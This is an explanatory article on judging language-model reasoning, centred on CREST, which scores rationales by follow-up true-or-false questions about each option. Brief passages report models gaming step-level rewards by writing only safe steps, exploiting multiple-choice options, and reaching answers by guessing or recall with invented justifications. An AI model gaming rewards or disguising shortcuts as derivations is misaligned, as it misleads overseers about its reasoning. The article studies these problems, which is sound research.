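# Scoring a language model's reasoning by how well it answers follow-up questions

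## Rationales, and why a correct answer is a weak test of them

Large language models tend to do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning before answering. This written reasoning is the rationale, or what much of the literature calls a chain of thought. It can be very short. If a model is asked where people put grapes just before checking out of a shop, with five places to choose from, it might write that the answer should be somewhere that holds groceries before payment and that a grocery cart fits best, then pick the cart. On a competition mathematics problem, the rationale may run to several pages.

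Because rationales help, developers train models to write better ones. They usually judge a rationale by its final answer, which is convenient because a program can compare two answers, while judging an argument may take an expert. But a model can misread the problem, guess, or make two errors that cancel, and still reach the right answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to grade the rationale itself. One way is to hold the rationale fixed, ask further questions about the same problem, and count how many the rationale helps a model answer correctly.

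### How models learn from their own rationales

Good rationales are slow and somewhat expensive to write by hand, so much of this work relies on self-training, in which a model learns from text it produced. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the approach in *STaR*. They began with a model of 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked rationales as examples. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for every question, and the researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer. Where the model failed, they showed it the correct answer as a hint and had it write a rationale leading to that answer, a step they call rationalization. They then trained the original model on all the rationales they had kept, with the hints removed, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option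 questions about everyday knowledge, the trained model reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that was trained to give answers directly.

The training step in that loop is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each successive word of a chosen text. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which followed in 2023, uses the same step but drops the hints. It samples many varied rationales for each question and keeps those that reach the correct answer. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as its main iterative baseline, while noting that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse predictor of its accuracy.

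Fine-tuning on the successes alone makes no use of the failures. Preference learning does. Its raw material is the preference pair: two responses to the same question, with one marked as better. In self-training, an obvious pair is a rationale that reached the right answer and one that did not. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train on such pairs, and Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, use it in CREST, their method for scoring rationales with follow-up questions. For each response, DPO measures how far training has moved its probability away from that under a reference copy of the model:

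s = β · log( π(response | question) / π₀(response | question) )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference copy, and β controls how far π may drift from π₀. The loss for a pair is −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ is the value of s for the better response, s₋ is the value for the worse one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as s₊ − s₋ grows, so training raises s₊ relative to s₋. Whoever built the pairs decided which response was better, and the formula doesn't include their reasons.

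Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has since become a standard way to train reasoning models. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer against a known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give the usual reward as 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this, samples a group of attempts at the same question and rates each one against the rest:

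Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An update then raises the probability of every word in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every word in the wrong ones, with a limit on how far one update can go. If one of the correct attempts was a guess accompanied by some algebra, that algebra also gets an advantage of about +1.7.

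All of these methods can rest on the assumption, stated by Zelikman and colleagues, that rationales leading to correct answers are of better quality than those leading to incorrect ones. This is reasonable on average, but it gives no assurance about any single rationale, and training acts on single rationales. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) makes this point theoretically. If only the final answer earns reward, a policy that finds the answer by a shortcut and invents a justification afterwards scores as well as one that reasons soundly, so optimization does not favor either one. Xu calls this the "clever slacker" problem.

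### Outcome rewards, process rewards and their price

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process-level reward depends on the reasoning, judged either step by step or as a whole. The best-known kind of process-level reward comes from a process reward model, a separate model that developers train to score each step of a rationale. In principle this solves the problem, because a bad step gets a low score even if the final answer happens to be correct.

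These labels are hard to get. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed to find the first false step in 237 solutions to very hard physics questions. They recruited physicists, who labelled 174 of the solutions before resources ran out. A second set of labels came from a structured debate between two language models. When the physicists and the models both identified a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 86% of cases, but on its exact location in only 43%.

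Language models can do the labelling instead. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, estimate that having a strong model score every step directly would take roughly 200 calls per problem, for ten solutions of twenty steps each. They instead used one call per problem to write a marking scheme, and trained a small model to apply it. An existing process reward model did poorly at spotting right answers with bad reasoning. Its F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) was about 0.38, compared with 0.69 for their scorer.

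Models can also game step scores. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to write only the steps it was very likely to get right, and early gains stalled. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) reported competitive results from reinforcement learning without a process reward model. These findings help explain why outcome rewards remain attractive.

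### How often a right answer hides bad reasoning

A response whose final answer is correct but whose reasoning is wrong is a flawed positive. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) tested Llama-2 7B, a small open model, on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that each require several facts. The model gave the correct answer in 59% of its solutions, but only 19% of those correct solutions had a valid rationale, or about one in nine of all solutions. GPT-4 judged the rationales with the relevant facts supplied, and its verdicts agreed moderately well with the authors' own on a sample of 100 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so a weak model scoring 59% was bound to reach many correct answers without valid reasoning.

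Kawabata and Sugawara also trained verifiers, models that pick the best of several solutions, on positive examples of varying quality. As they replaced solutions that had correct answers with ones that also had valid rationales, the verifiers got better at picking out sound reasoning, but their rate of picking correct answers barely changed. Answer accuracy alone would not have shown whether this skill had improved.

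Stronger models do better on open-ended mathematics, but the problem is still large. Ding and colleagues sampled solutions from three models of between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters and found that 20% to 40% of those with correct answers contained flawed reasoning ("flawed positives"). A language model made these judgements too. Ding and colleagues observed that many such judges are overcritical and object to trifles like an unsimplified fraction, so the range depends on how strict the judge is. As one 7-billion-parameter model was trained on outcomes with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed near 30%.

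Flawed positives were still of some use. They were most common on problems that a model could seldom solve, where a shortcut may be the only way to earn any reward. When Ding and colleagues penalized flawed positives as heavily as wrong answers, the model ended up better on a competition mathematics test but improved more slowly at the start. Their method, FAPO, instead gives a sound solution 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO then compares each score with the group average, which is below zero while wrong attempts outnumber sound ones. A flawed positive therefore counts as a success until sound attempts outnumber wrong ones and the average rises above zero, after which it counts as a failure.

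Mang and colleagues had four annotators review correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards, and sorted the flaws they found into six types.

| Type | What happens | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x happens to be 2 | 34 |
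| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method yields the right number | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | A few cases stand in for a proof | Testing n = 1, 2, 3 and declaring the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The correct expression appears with no derivation | Several confused lines, then x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | An unproved simplification happens to hold | Assuming that the triangle of largest area is equilateral | 18 |
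| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not touch the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

A miracle step is more serious than a sign error that the absolute value removes, because it leaves the answer with no supporting argument, while most of the argument is still sound after the sign error. To investigate the cause of miracle steps, the authors had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with the other types of error. The authors suspect that the model memorized answers in earlier training and jumps to them when its derivation fails, but they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational.

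The problem is smaller in more recent models, but it remains. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 154 solutions with correct answers, and 24 of these, about one in six, contained a genuine error. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for solutions that reach the answer by search, guessing or recall at the point where the problem calls for a derivation. Across eleven models, such shortcuts lay behind 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. GPT-4.1, included as a deliberately weak reference, had the highest rate, and most of the newer models fell between 8% and 24%. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems, appearing in 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The true rates are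 probably higher, since the automatic detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts had identified.

A shortcut of this kind need not contain a false step, so even a perfect error-finder would miss some of them. One model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until they fitted. Every line may be true, but the solution doesn't use the number theory that the problem was meant to test. When Ren and colleagues tried an ordinary step checker on such cases, it found no errors in about 15% of the shortcut solutions and flagged local slips in 53% of the honest ones.

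### Why multiple choice makes luck common

Zelikman and colleagues had already seen where their premise was weakest. They noted that when chance performance is high, as with yes/no decisions, many poor rationales survive the filter, and they left the problem of removing them open. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, put the point into a formula. With n options, the chance that bad reasoning still ends on the right one is

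(1 − g) · p + g / n

where g is the share of pure guessing and p is the chance that the model favours the right option for some other reason, such as the wrong ones looking silly. Pure guessing succeeds 50% of the time with two options, 25% with four and 10% with ten. Weak wrong options can matter more than the number of options. If a model guesses half the time on a four-option question, and otherwise eliminates its way to the right option with probability 0.8, flawed reasoning earns the reward in more than half of all cases.

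The answer options can also give away information. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports that Qwen3 32B scored 13 points above chance when shown the options without the question. Some of this is legitimate inference, since models often work out what the missing question must have been and then answer it, according to *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025). A slightly wrong calculation can also lead a model to the correct option if that option is the closest to its result, which *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) records in a small share of cases. In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a question about two pairs of magnets, the model read the first pair as attracting, though the picture showed two south poles facing each other. It still chose the correct option,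 so an outcome reward would have given it full credit.

Guo and colleagues report that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 responded by discarding multiple-choice questions or rewriting them as open ones. Guo and colleagues' own experiments suggest that better wrong options can keep the format usable. They cut questions down to two options, trained Qwen2-7B on them, and tested it on ten-option questions. The model scored 39.9% when the wrong option in training was the least tempting one available, 46.7% when it was chosen at random, and 47.0% when it was the most tempting. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the least tempting options.

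Harder answer options make lucky answers rarer, but each rationale is still scored only on whether its answer is right. Paying experts to read every rationale would cost too much, so we need a cheaper test that can tell a good rationale from one that reached the right answer by luck.

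## How follow-up questions score a rationale

A multiple-choice question with a known answer can be turned into several follow-up questions, one for each option, without anyone writing or labelling anything new. If D is the correct option out of five, the answer to "Is D correct?" is yes, and the answer to the same question about A, B, C or E is no. Lee and colleagues use these follow-up questions in CREST (Consistency-driven Rationale Evaluation for Self-Training). A model writes a rationale for the original question and then, given that rationale, judges whether each option is correct. The rationale gets one point for each correct judgement.

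### How CREST computes the score

Lee and colleagues used three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA (CSQA) has five options per question. ARC consists of grade-school science questions, nearly all with four options. ReClor consists of logical reasoning problems from American graduate admission exams and their preparation books, each with a passage, a question about it and four options. The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), all small and open.

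For each question, the model writes N = 16 rationales of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It picks its words with some randomness, so the attempts differ. Each rationale then goes back into a prompt, below the question and its options, and the prompt ends with "Therefore, the answer is". The model completes the sentence with an option, this time without randomness. The result is the answer score:

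z = 1 if the model's answer is the known correct one, otherwise 0

This is an ordinary outcome reward, and STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning go no further. CREST then adds the follow-up questions. The prompt keeps the passage, the question, the options and the rationale, and gains one line asking whether a particular option is the correct answer. It now ends with "Therefore, (option) is", and the model continues with either "the correct answer" or "not the correct answer". The model does this once for each of the F options. Each option has its own prompt, so the model never sees its verdicts on the others. The follow-up score is the number of correct verdicts:

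z̃ = 1(p̃₁ = ã₁) + 1(p̃₂ = ã₂) + … + 1(p̃_F = ã_F)

Here p̃₁ is the model's verdict on the first option, ã₁ is the correct verdict, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, so the score is a whole number from 0 to F.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a question about which activity would most likely appear on a weather map: satellite, seismic, volcanic or hurricane. One rationale is that weather maps show weather phenomena, and hurricanes are the only weather phenomenon listed. Given this rationale, the model rejects the first three options and accepts the fourth, for a score of 4. Another rationale is that hurricanes, satellites and volcanoes all matter when studying the weather, and it ends with hurricane as the answer. Given this one, the model accepts satellite, volcanic and hurricane and rejects only seismic. Two of its four verdicts are correct, so the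 score is 2. Both rationales reach the correct final answer (z = 1), so a filter on final answers would have kept both.

The evaluator is the model that reads a rationale and answers questions from it. In CREST, this is the same model that wrote the rationale, before it is trained using the scores. CREST doesn't use an expert or a stronger model, which keeps the method inexpensive. It generates 16 rationales for each of ReClor's 4,638 training questions, which gives about 74,000 rationales and 297,000 follow-up questions. Llama 3 8B answered all the follow-up questions in about 2.2 GPU hours, compared with 12 for writing the rationales.

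In other papers, a "follow-up question" often means a challenge to an answer the model has already given. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, questioned or misled conversational models after they had answered, and found that the models often abandoned correct answers. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) varies the tone of such challenges, with prompts that are rude, claim that most people disagree, or cite an expert. These tests measure whether a model keeps its answer under pressure. In CREST, the evaluator reads the same rationale several times and answers a slightly different question each time, with no dialogue and no user who objects.

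The score z̃ also rates the rationale as a whole, so unlike the output of a process reward model, it doesn't show where an error lies. A false step doesn't lower the score if it leaves all the verdicts unchanged, and if a verdict is wrong, the score doesn't show which sentence misled the evaluator.

### Where the option-by-option question came from

Lee and colleagues took this type of question from *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether a model that picks the right option also labels the other options as wrong. Wang and colleagues used knowledge questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and MedMCQA, a medical one. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly regardless of option order. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, without supplying a rationale.

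The models accepted correct options more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. On the MMLU questions, without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B accepted the correct option 93.3% of the time but rejected wrong options only 43.7% of the time. The much larger Llama 3 70B rejected wrong options 41.7% of the time, and GPT-4o 73.0%. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above". Llama 3 8B chose it only 18.3% of the time, although it had answered these questions correctly in every ordering of the original options. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may choose the least incorrect option without identifying it as the only correct one.

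This makes the option-by-option question demanding, so it can reveal something the original question does not. It also means that the score partly reflects the evaluator's own tendencies. If Llama 3 8B had the same accuracy on a four-option question, its expected score would be 0.933 + 3 × 0.437, or about 2.2 out of 4. It would score this low without being shown any rationale, even on questions it reliably answers correctly.

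### The file-sharing example

Lee and colleagues print five rationales that a model wrote for one CSQA question, which asks what a person needs to be connected to in order to share files. The options are a freeway, radio, wires, a computer network (the correct answer) and an electrical circuit.

| z | z̃ | The rationale, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | A freeway is a long road. Radio is for broadcasting. Wires carry power and telecommunications. A computer network lets computers exchange data, so it is the answer. |
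| 1 | 4 | A computer network is a group of connected computers. Being connected to one allows file sharing. The definition of a network then appears again. |
| 1 | 3 | Sharing files takes a computer network, which lets users share files, printers and applications. |
| 1 | 2 | Sharing files takes a computer network. Wires can connect you to one, so with wires you can share files. |
| 0 | not reported | Sharing files takes a computer network. Networks consist of computers connected by wires, so the answer is wires. |

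The ranking is sensible at the top and bottom. In the top rationale, the model goes through the options and then names the answer, so the evaluator has information it can use for nearly every follow-up question. The rationale never mentions the electrical circuit, but the evaluator still rejected that option, perhaps because the last sentence had named a different answer. In the rationale that scored 2, the model begins to focus on wires, and Lee and colleagues comment that a reader would be unsure whether the answer was wires or the network.

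That confusion can't explain the whole score. A score of 2 out of 5 means three wrong verdicts, and confusing wires with the network could produce at most two, if the evaluator accepted wires and rejected the network. The evaluator must therefore also have accepted at least one of the freeway, the radio and the electrical circuit. None of these appears in the rationale, so some of the lost points came from the evaluator's own error.

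The middle of the ranking is harder to defend. The rationale that scored 3 is short and accurate, and it explains what a network has to do with sharing files. The one that scored 4 mostly repeats a definition. Many readers would rank the first above the second or call them equal. A one-point difference between two individual rationales is weak evidence about which is better.

### What a given score can mean

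The correct answer to the original question determines the correct verdicts on all F follow-up questions. Anyone who knows that the answer is the computer network also knows to reject the freeway. An evaluator that consistently treats a wrong option as the answer will get exactly two verdicts wrong, because it will accept that option and reject the correct one.

Suppose the evaluator accepts k of the wrong options. Then z̃ = F − k if it also accepts the correct option, and z̃ = F − 1 − k if it rejects the correct option. This gives the following scores, which Lee and colleagues don't work out themselves.

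| Options that the evaluator accepts | Score | With 4 options | With 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | F | 4 | 5 |
| The correct one and one wrong one | F − 1 | 3 | 4 |
| None | F − 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Only one wrong one | F − 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All of them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every wrong one, but not the correct one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With five options, a rationale that consistently supports a wrong answer scores 3. The last file-sharing rationale argues for wires throughout. Its z̃ is not reported, but an evaluator that followed the argument would have given it 3, the same as the short, accurate rationale and more than the muddled one that reached the correct answer. An evaluator that rejects every option gives every rationale a 4, because four of the five correct verdicts are rejections. One that accepts every option gives every rationale a 1, and one that tosses a coin for each option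 gives 2.5 on average.

A high score does not necessarily mean good reasoning. Only one pattern of verdicts earns a full score, but a rationale can produce that pattern without containing an argument. For example, an evaluator can reach five correct verdicts from a rationale consisting only of the words "the answer is a computer network".

For the rationales most important to CREST, those with z = 1, the model's own answer is the correct one, so z̃ counts how many verdicts agree with the choice the model has just made from the same rationale. An evaluator that never contradicted itself would give F to every rationale with a correct answer, whether the reasoning was sound or the answer was lucky, and F − 2 to every rationale with a wrong one. The follow-up questions would then add no information beyond z.

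z̃ can therefore separate good rationales from lucky ones only because real evaluators answer inconsistently. The method relies on them being more inconsistent when the rationale is vague or confused, as in the weather map example, where a loose remark about satellites and volcanoes led the evaluator to accept both. This is plausible, but the evaluator also sees the question and the options, so its mistakes can come from those, or from a general tendency to answer yes, as easily as from the rationale.

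### The scores that the models gave

Using Llama 3 8B, Lee and colleagues found that rationales with wrong answers had lower follow-up scores than those with correct answers and were much less likely to get every follow-up question right. They take this correlation between z and z̃ as a sign that z̃ reflects the quality of a rationale. But some of the correlation is built in, because an evaluator that merely stuck to its own answers would also produce it, giving F to rationales with correct answers and F − 2 to those with wrong ones.

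The CSQA scores look much like this. About 60% of the rationales with wrong answers scored exactly 3, the score for consistently supporting one wrong option out of five. Answering the follow-up questions by coin toss would give a 3 about 31% of the time. An evaluator can also reach 3 by accepting the correct option along with two wrong ones, so some of the 60% may not be consistent errors. Still, consistent error is the natural explanation when the model has just chosen a wrong option. If that explanation is right, most of these rationales led the evaluator to consistently support the wrong answer.

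Lee and colleagues report how many rationales with correct answers received each score. The table shows their counts for two of the question sets, converted to percentages.

| Questions | Evaluator | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | Llama 3 8B | under 1 | 19 | 23 | 32 | 25 | – |
| ReClor | Gemma 7B | under 1 | 47 | 21 | 19 | 13 | – |
| ReClor | Phi-2 | under 1 | 69 | 19 | 8 | 3 | – |
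| CSQA | Llama 3 8B | under 1 | 2 | 7 | 17 | 33 | 42 |
| CSQA | Gemma 7B | under 1 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| CSQA | Phi-2 | under 1 | 6 | 13 | 23 | 31 | 27 |

On ReClor, Llama 3 8B wrote 34,520 rationales that led to the correct answer, and 8,737 of them passed all four follow-up questions. With the other three-quarters, the model contradicted its own correct answer at least once while reading the same text. On ARC, which was much easier, about 74% of Llama's correct-answer rationales scored 4, the maximum for nearly all ARC questions. Requiring a full score therefore removes a far larger share of rationales on hard material than on easy material.

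Phi-2's results on ReClor are the strangest. Of its 31,712 rationales with correct answers, 21,936 scored exactly 1, and only 794 passed all four questions. Phi-2 most likely accepted every option when it scored 1, but this is an inference, since Lee and colleagues publish only the totals and not the individual verdicts. The other way to score 1 is to reject the correct option and accept two of the wrong ones. To get these results that way, Phi-2 would have had to reject, thousands of times, the option it had just picked from the same rationale. Scores of 0 also require the evaluator to reject the correct option, and they are rare for every model.

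This reading is more credible because the models Wang and colleagues tested also leaned towards accepting options. Other work suggests the lean isn't universal. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from sentences containing words like "probably" and "might". Most models favoured one answer whatever the logic required, but some favoured yes and others no. Wording the same negation differently also changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

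The direction of such a lean strongly affects z̃. On a five-option question, a model that always answers no gets 4 points and one that always answers yes gets 1, though neither has learned anything from the rationale. Hasan and colleagues avoid this by measuring accuracy separately on questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct, then reporting the lower figure, so both models would get 0.

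Phi-2 doesn't seem to answer yes to every follow-up question on every dataset. Only about 4% of its correct-answer rationales scored 1 on ARC, and about 6% on CSQA. Phi-2 also did better on these datasets, where 86% of its ARC rationales and 61% of its CSQA rationales led to the correct answer, compared with 43% on ReClor, where guessing would get 25%. Perhaps Phi-2 defaults to yes when it can't distinguish the options. ReClor's long passages, which the other two datasets lack, might also contribute. Gemma 7B shows a milder version of the same pattern, with 47% of its correct-answer rationales scoring 1 on ReClor and 8% on CSQA.

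When 69% of rationales get the same low score, the score can't rank them against one another. The low scores also don't show that Phi-2's rationales were worse than Llama's. Each model graded its own work, so a low score may mean that the model writes rationales poorly, reads them poorly or both. Lee and colleagues did not have the models grade each other's rationales in this comparison, which would have helped distinguish between these causes.

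### Why the options should perhaps not count equally

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the verdicts has the weakness of counting every option equally. They imagine a question whose correct answer is A and two rationales that both score 2. With the first, the evaluator is right about A and B. With the second, it is right about B and C. Although the first rationale helped the evaluator recognize the correct answer and the second only helped it rule out two wrong ones, z̃ is the same for both.

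If the question has four options, the difference is even greater than this suggests. An evaluator that is right only about B and C has rejected A and accepted D, so it consistently supports D. The evaluator with the first rationale has accepted A, C and D, so it is undecided but hasn't ruled out the correct answer, A. CREST reduces this problem by using z alongside z̃ in training, so a rationale that leads to D as the final answer can't count as a good example on its follow-up score alone. Lee and colleagues leave a weighted version of the score to future work.

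The work on verifiers also mentions that questions about wrong options are harder for language models than questions about correct ones, citing an earlier study, *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023). That study took problems from ReClor and had crowdworkers write a sentence for each option explaining why one should choose it or rule it out. It used these explanations to make 3,003 subquestions about 943 of the problems. Each subquestion asks why a particular option is right or wrong, and the possible answers are the explanations written for the four options.

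The models usually identified why the correct option was correct, but they were much worse at identifying why the wrong options were wrong. On those questions, the best language model was about 20 percentage points less accurate than people. With four options, three of the four points in z̃ come from verdicts on wrong options, so the score depends mostly on what models do worst.

These subquestions also require a model to identify the reason for ruling an option out, whereas a CREST follow-up question requires only the verdict. In CREST, an evaluator gets the same point for rejecting the freeway whether it does so because roads don't carry files or because the rationale named a different option in its last line.

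## Training on the score, and the results of the CREST experiments

Lee and colleagues use the follow-up score in two stages of training. They first fine-tune the model on rationales that reached the right answer and scored well enough on the follow-up questions. They then train it on pairs of rationales, some of which are ranked by follow-up score. The resulting models were more accurate than those from the other self-training methods in the experiments, by margins ranging from a single test question to several percentage points.

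### Filtering with a tolerance

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every rationale with a correct final answer. CREST keeps a rationale only if

z = 1 and z̃ ≥ F − t

The tolerance t is the maximum number of wrong verdicts that a rationale may lead to. At t = 0, only rationales with a full score are kept. At t = F, the second condition excludes nothing and the method becomes rejection sampling. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to write each remaining rationale and its answer when given the question.

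Four of the five file-sharing rationales show the filter at work.

| Rationale | z | z̃ | Rejection sampling | CREST with t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive: defines a computer network twice | 1 | 4 | keeps | keeps |
| Concise: explains that a network lets users share files | 1 | 3 | keeps | keeps |
| Muddled: drifts from the network to wires | 1 | 2 | keeps | drops |
| Wrong: concludes that the answer is wires | 0 | not reported | drops | drops |

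The question has five options, so a tolerance of 2 requires at least 3 points. This removes the muddled rationale, which rejection sampling would have kept. A tolerance of 1 would also remove the concise rationale but keep the repetitive one.

A strict filter leaves much less to train on. Of the rationales with correct answers that Llama 3 8B wrote for ReClor, a tolerance of t = 0 keeps 25%, t = 1 keeps 57%, t = 2 keeps 80% and t = 3 keeps over 99%. When Lee and colleagues varied the tolerance, accuracy peaked at the lenient settings of t = 2 on ARC and CSQA and t = 3 on ReClor. Going by the published counts, these settings discarded about 2% of the correct-answer rationales on ARC, 8% on CSQA and 0.6% on ReClor, where only rationales that scored 0 failed.

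The strictest setting gives better evidence that the score identifies useful rationales. On CSQA, training only on the 42% of Llama's correct-answer rationales with a full score gave higher accuracy than training on all of them, and the same happened on ARC. Training on a random 42% would have shown whether using less data helped by itself, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Two sets of preference pairs

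Fine-tuning treats every surviving rationale as equally good, whereas the preference stage compares rationales written for the same question. Lee and colleagues build two sets of pairs, called answer pairs and follow-up pairs here. For answer pairs, they match each rationale that reached the right answer with each one that reached a wrong answer, and prefer the one with the right answer. For follow-up pairs, they match rationales that all reached the right answer, and prefer the one with the higher z̃. Two rationales with equal scores don't form a pair.

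The four file-sharing rationales give three answer pairs, in which the repetitive, concise and muddled rationales are each better than the wrong one. They also give three follow-up pairs:

- repetitive over concise (4 against 3)
- repetitive over muddled (4 against 2)
- concise over muddled (3 against 2)

The muddled rationale still appears in the pairs even though the filter dropped it, because the pairs are drawn from everything the model wrote. It is preferred in one pair and rejected in two. It makes sense to prefer the concise rationale to the muddled one, but preferring the repetitive rationale to the concise one pushes the model towards padding. DPO nevertheless gives that pair the same weight as a pair whose scores differ by four points.

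The follow-up scores of rationales with wrong answers never affect training. The filter discards these rationales, the follow-up pairs exclude them, and the answer pairs depend only on z. On ReClor, more than half of Llama's rationales had wrong answers, so more than half of the follow-up questions were used only for analysis.

Follow-up pairs can be informative on questions the model always gets right. If all 16 rationales reach the correct answer, there are no answer pairs, just as GRPO assigns no advantage when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. But any difference in the rationales' follow-up scores still produces follow-up pairs.

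The setting λ is the share of training pairs that come from the follow-up set. With λ = 0.4 and 10,000 pairs, 4,000 are follow-up pairs and 6,000 are answer pairs. For Llama 3 8B on ReClor, the best setting was λ = 0.6 with 5,000 training steps of eight pairs each, for a total of 24,000 follow-up pairs and 16,000 answer pairs. DPO starts from the model produced by the filtering stage, which also serves as the initial reference copy.

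This run took about 42 GPU hours, including 7.4 for fine-tuning and 19.2 for preference learning. The follow-up questions account for only about 5% of the total. Preference learning accounts for nearly half, but a method that used only answer pairs would also require it.

### Results on the three question sets

Lee and colleagues trained each model separately on each question set, then tested it on 1,000 questions from ReClor, 1,172 from ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and 1,221 from CSQA. They compared CREST with STaR, rejection sampling and Self-motivated Learning. Self-motivated Learning trains a separate reward model to score rationales that lead to right answers above those that lead to wrong ones, then uses it for reinforcement learning. They ran STaR for only one round to keep the comparison even, so its results may be lower than the full iterative version would achieve.

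The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. In the last column, the model learned to give the answer without a rationale.

| Model and questions | STaR | Rejection sampling | Self-motivated Learning | CREST, filtering only | Full CREST | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ReClor | 58.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 78.0 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 80.8 |
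| Llama 3 8B, CSQA | 76.2 | 78.5 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Gemma 7B, ReClor | 58.4 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 7B, ARC-Challenge | 82.3 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 7B, CSQA | 77.6 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 84.4 |
| Phi-2, ReClor | 56.0 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 79.5 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Phi-2, CSQA | 72.9 | 74.4 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 76.3 |

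Full CREST beats the other self-training methods in all nine rows. Filtering always improves on rejection sampling, and preference learning always improves on filtering. The largest gains are on ReClor, where Llama 3 8B went from 64.4% with rejection sampling to 66.1% with filtering and 69.5% with full CREST. The same model scored 45.7% before any training when it wrote a rationale before answering, so most of its improvement came from rejection sampling.

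Many of the other margins are tiny. On CSQA, Gemma scored 80.67% with CREST and 80.59% with Self-motivated Learning, a difference of one question out of 1,221. The lead with Phi-2 is also one question.

### How much of the gain could be chance

Lee and colleagues report one accuracy for each combination of model, method and question set, with no repeated runs or error bars, but training the same model twice can give different results. In *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B, which is closely related to the model in CREST, on the same data with the same settings. Its accuracy on 500 ReClor questions changed by 1.4 points, and 71 of the 500 answers switched between right and wrong.

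If a rerun switched the same share of answers on ReClor's 1,000 test questions, 142 answers would change. If each switch was as likely to help as to hurt, the number of correct answers would typically change by about 12, the square root of 142. CREST's lead of 51 questions over rejection sampling is far larger than that. Its lead of 17 over Self-motivated Learning and the gain of 17 from filtering could each easily be due to chance. This estimate is rough because Liu and colleagues trained on short answers, and models that write long rationales may vary more.

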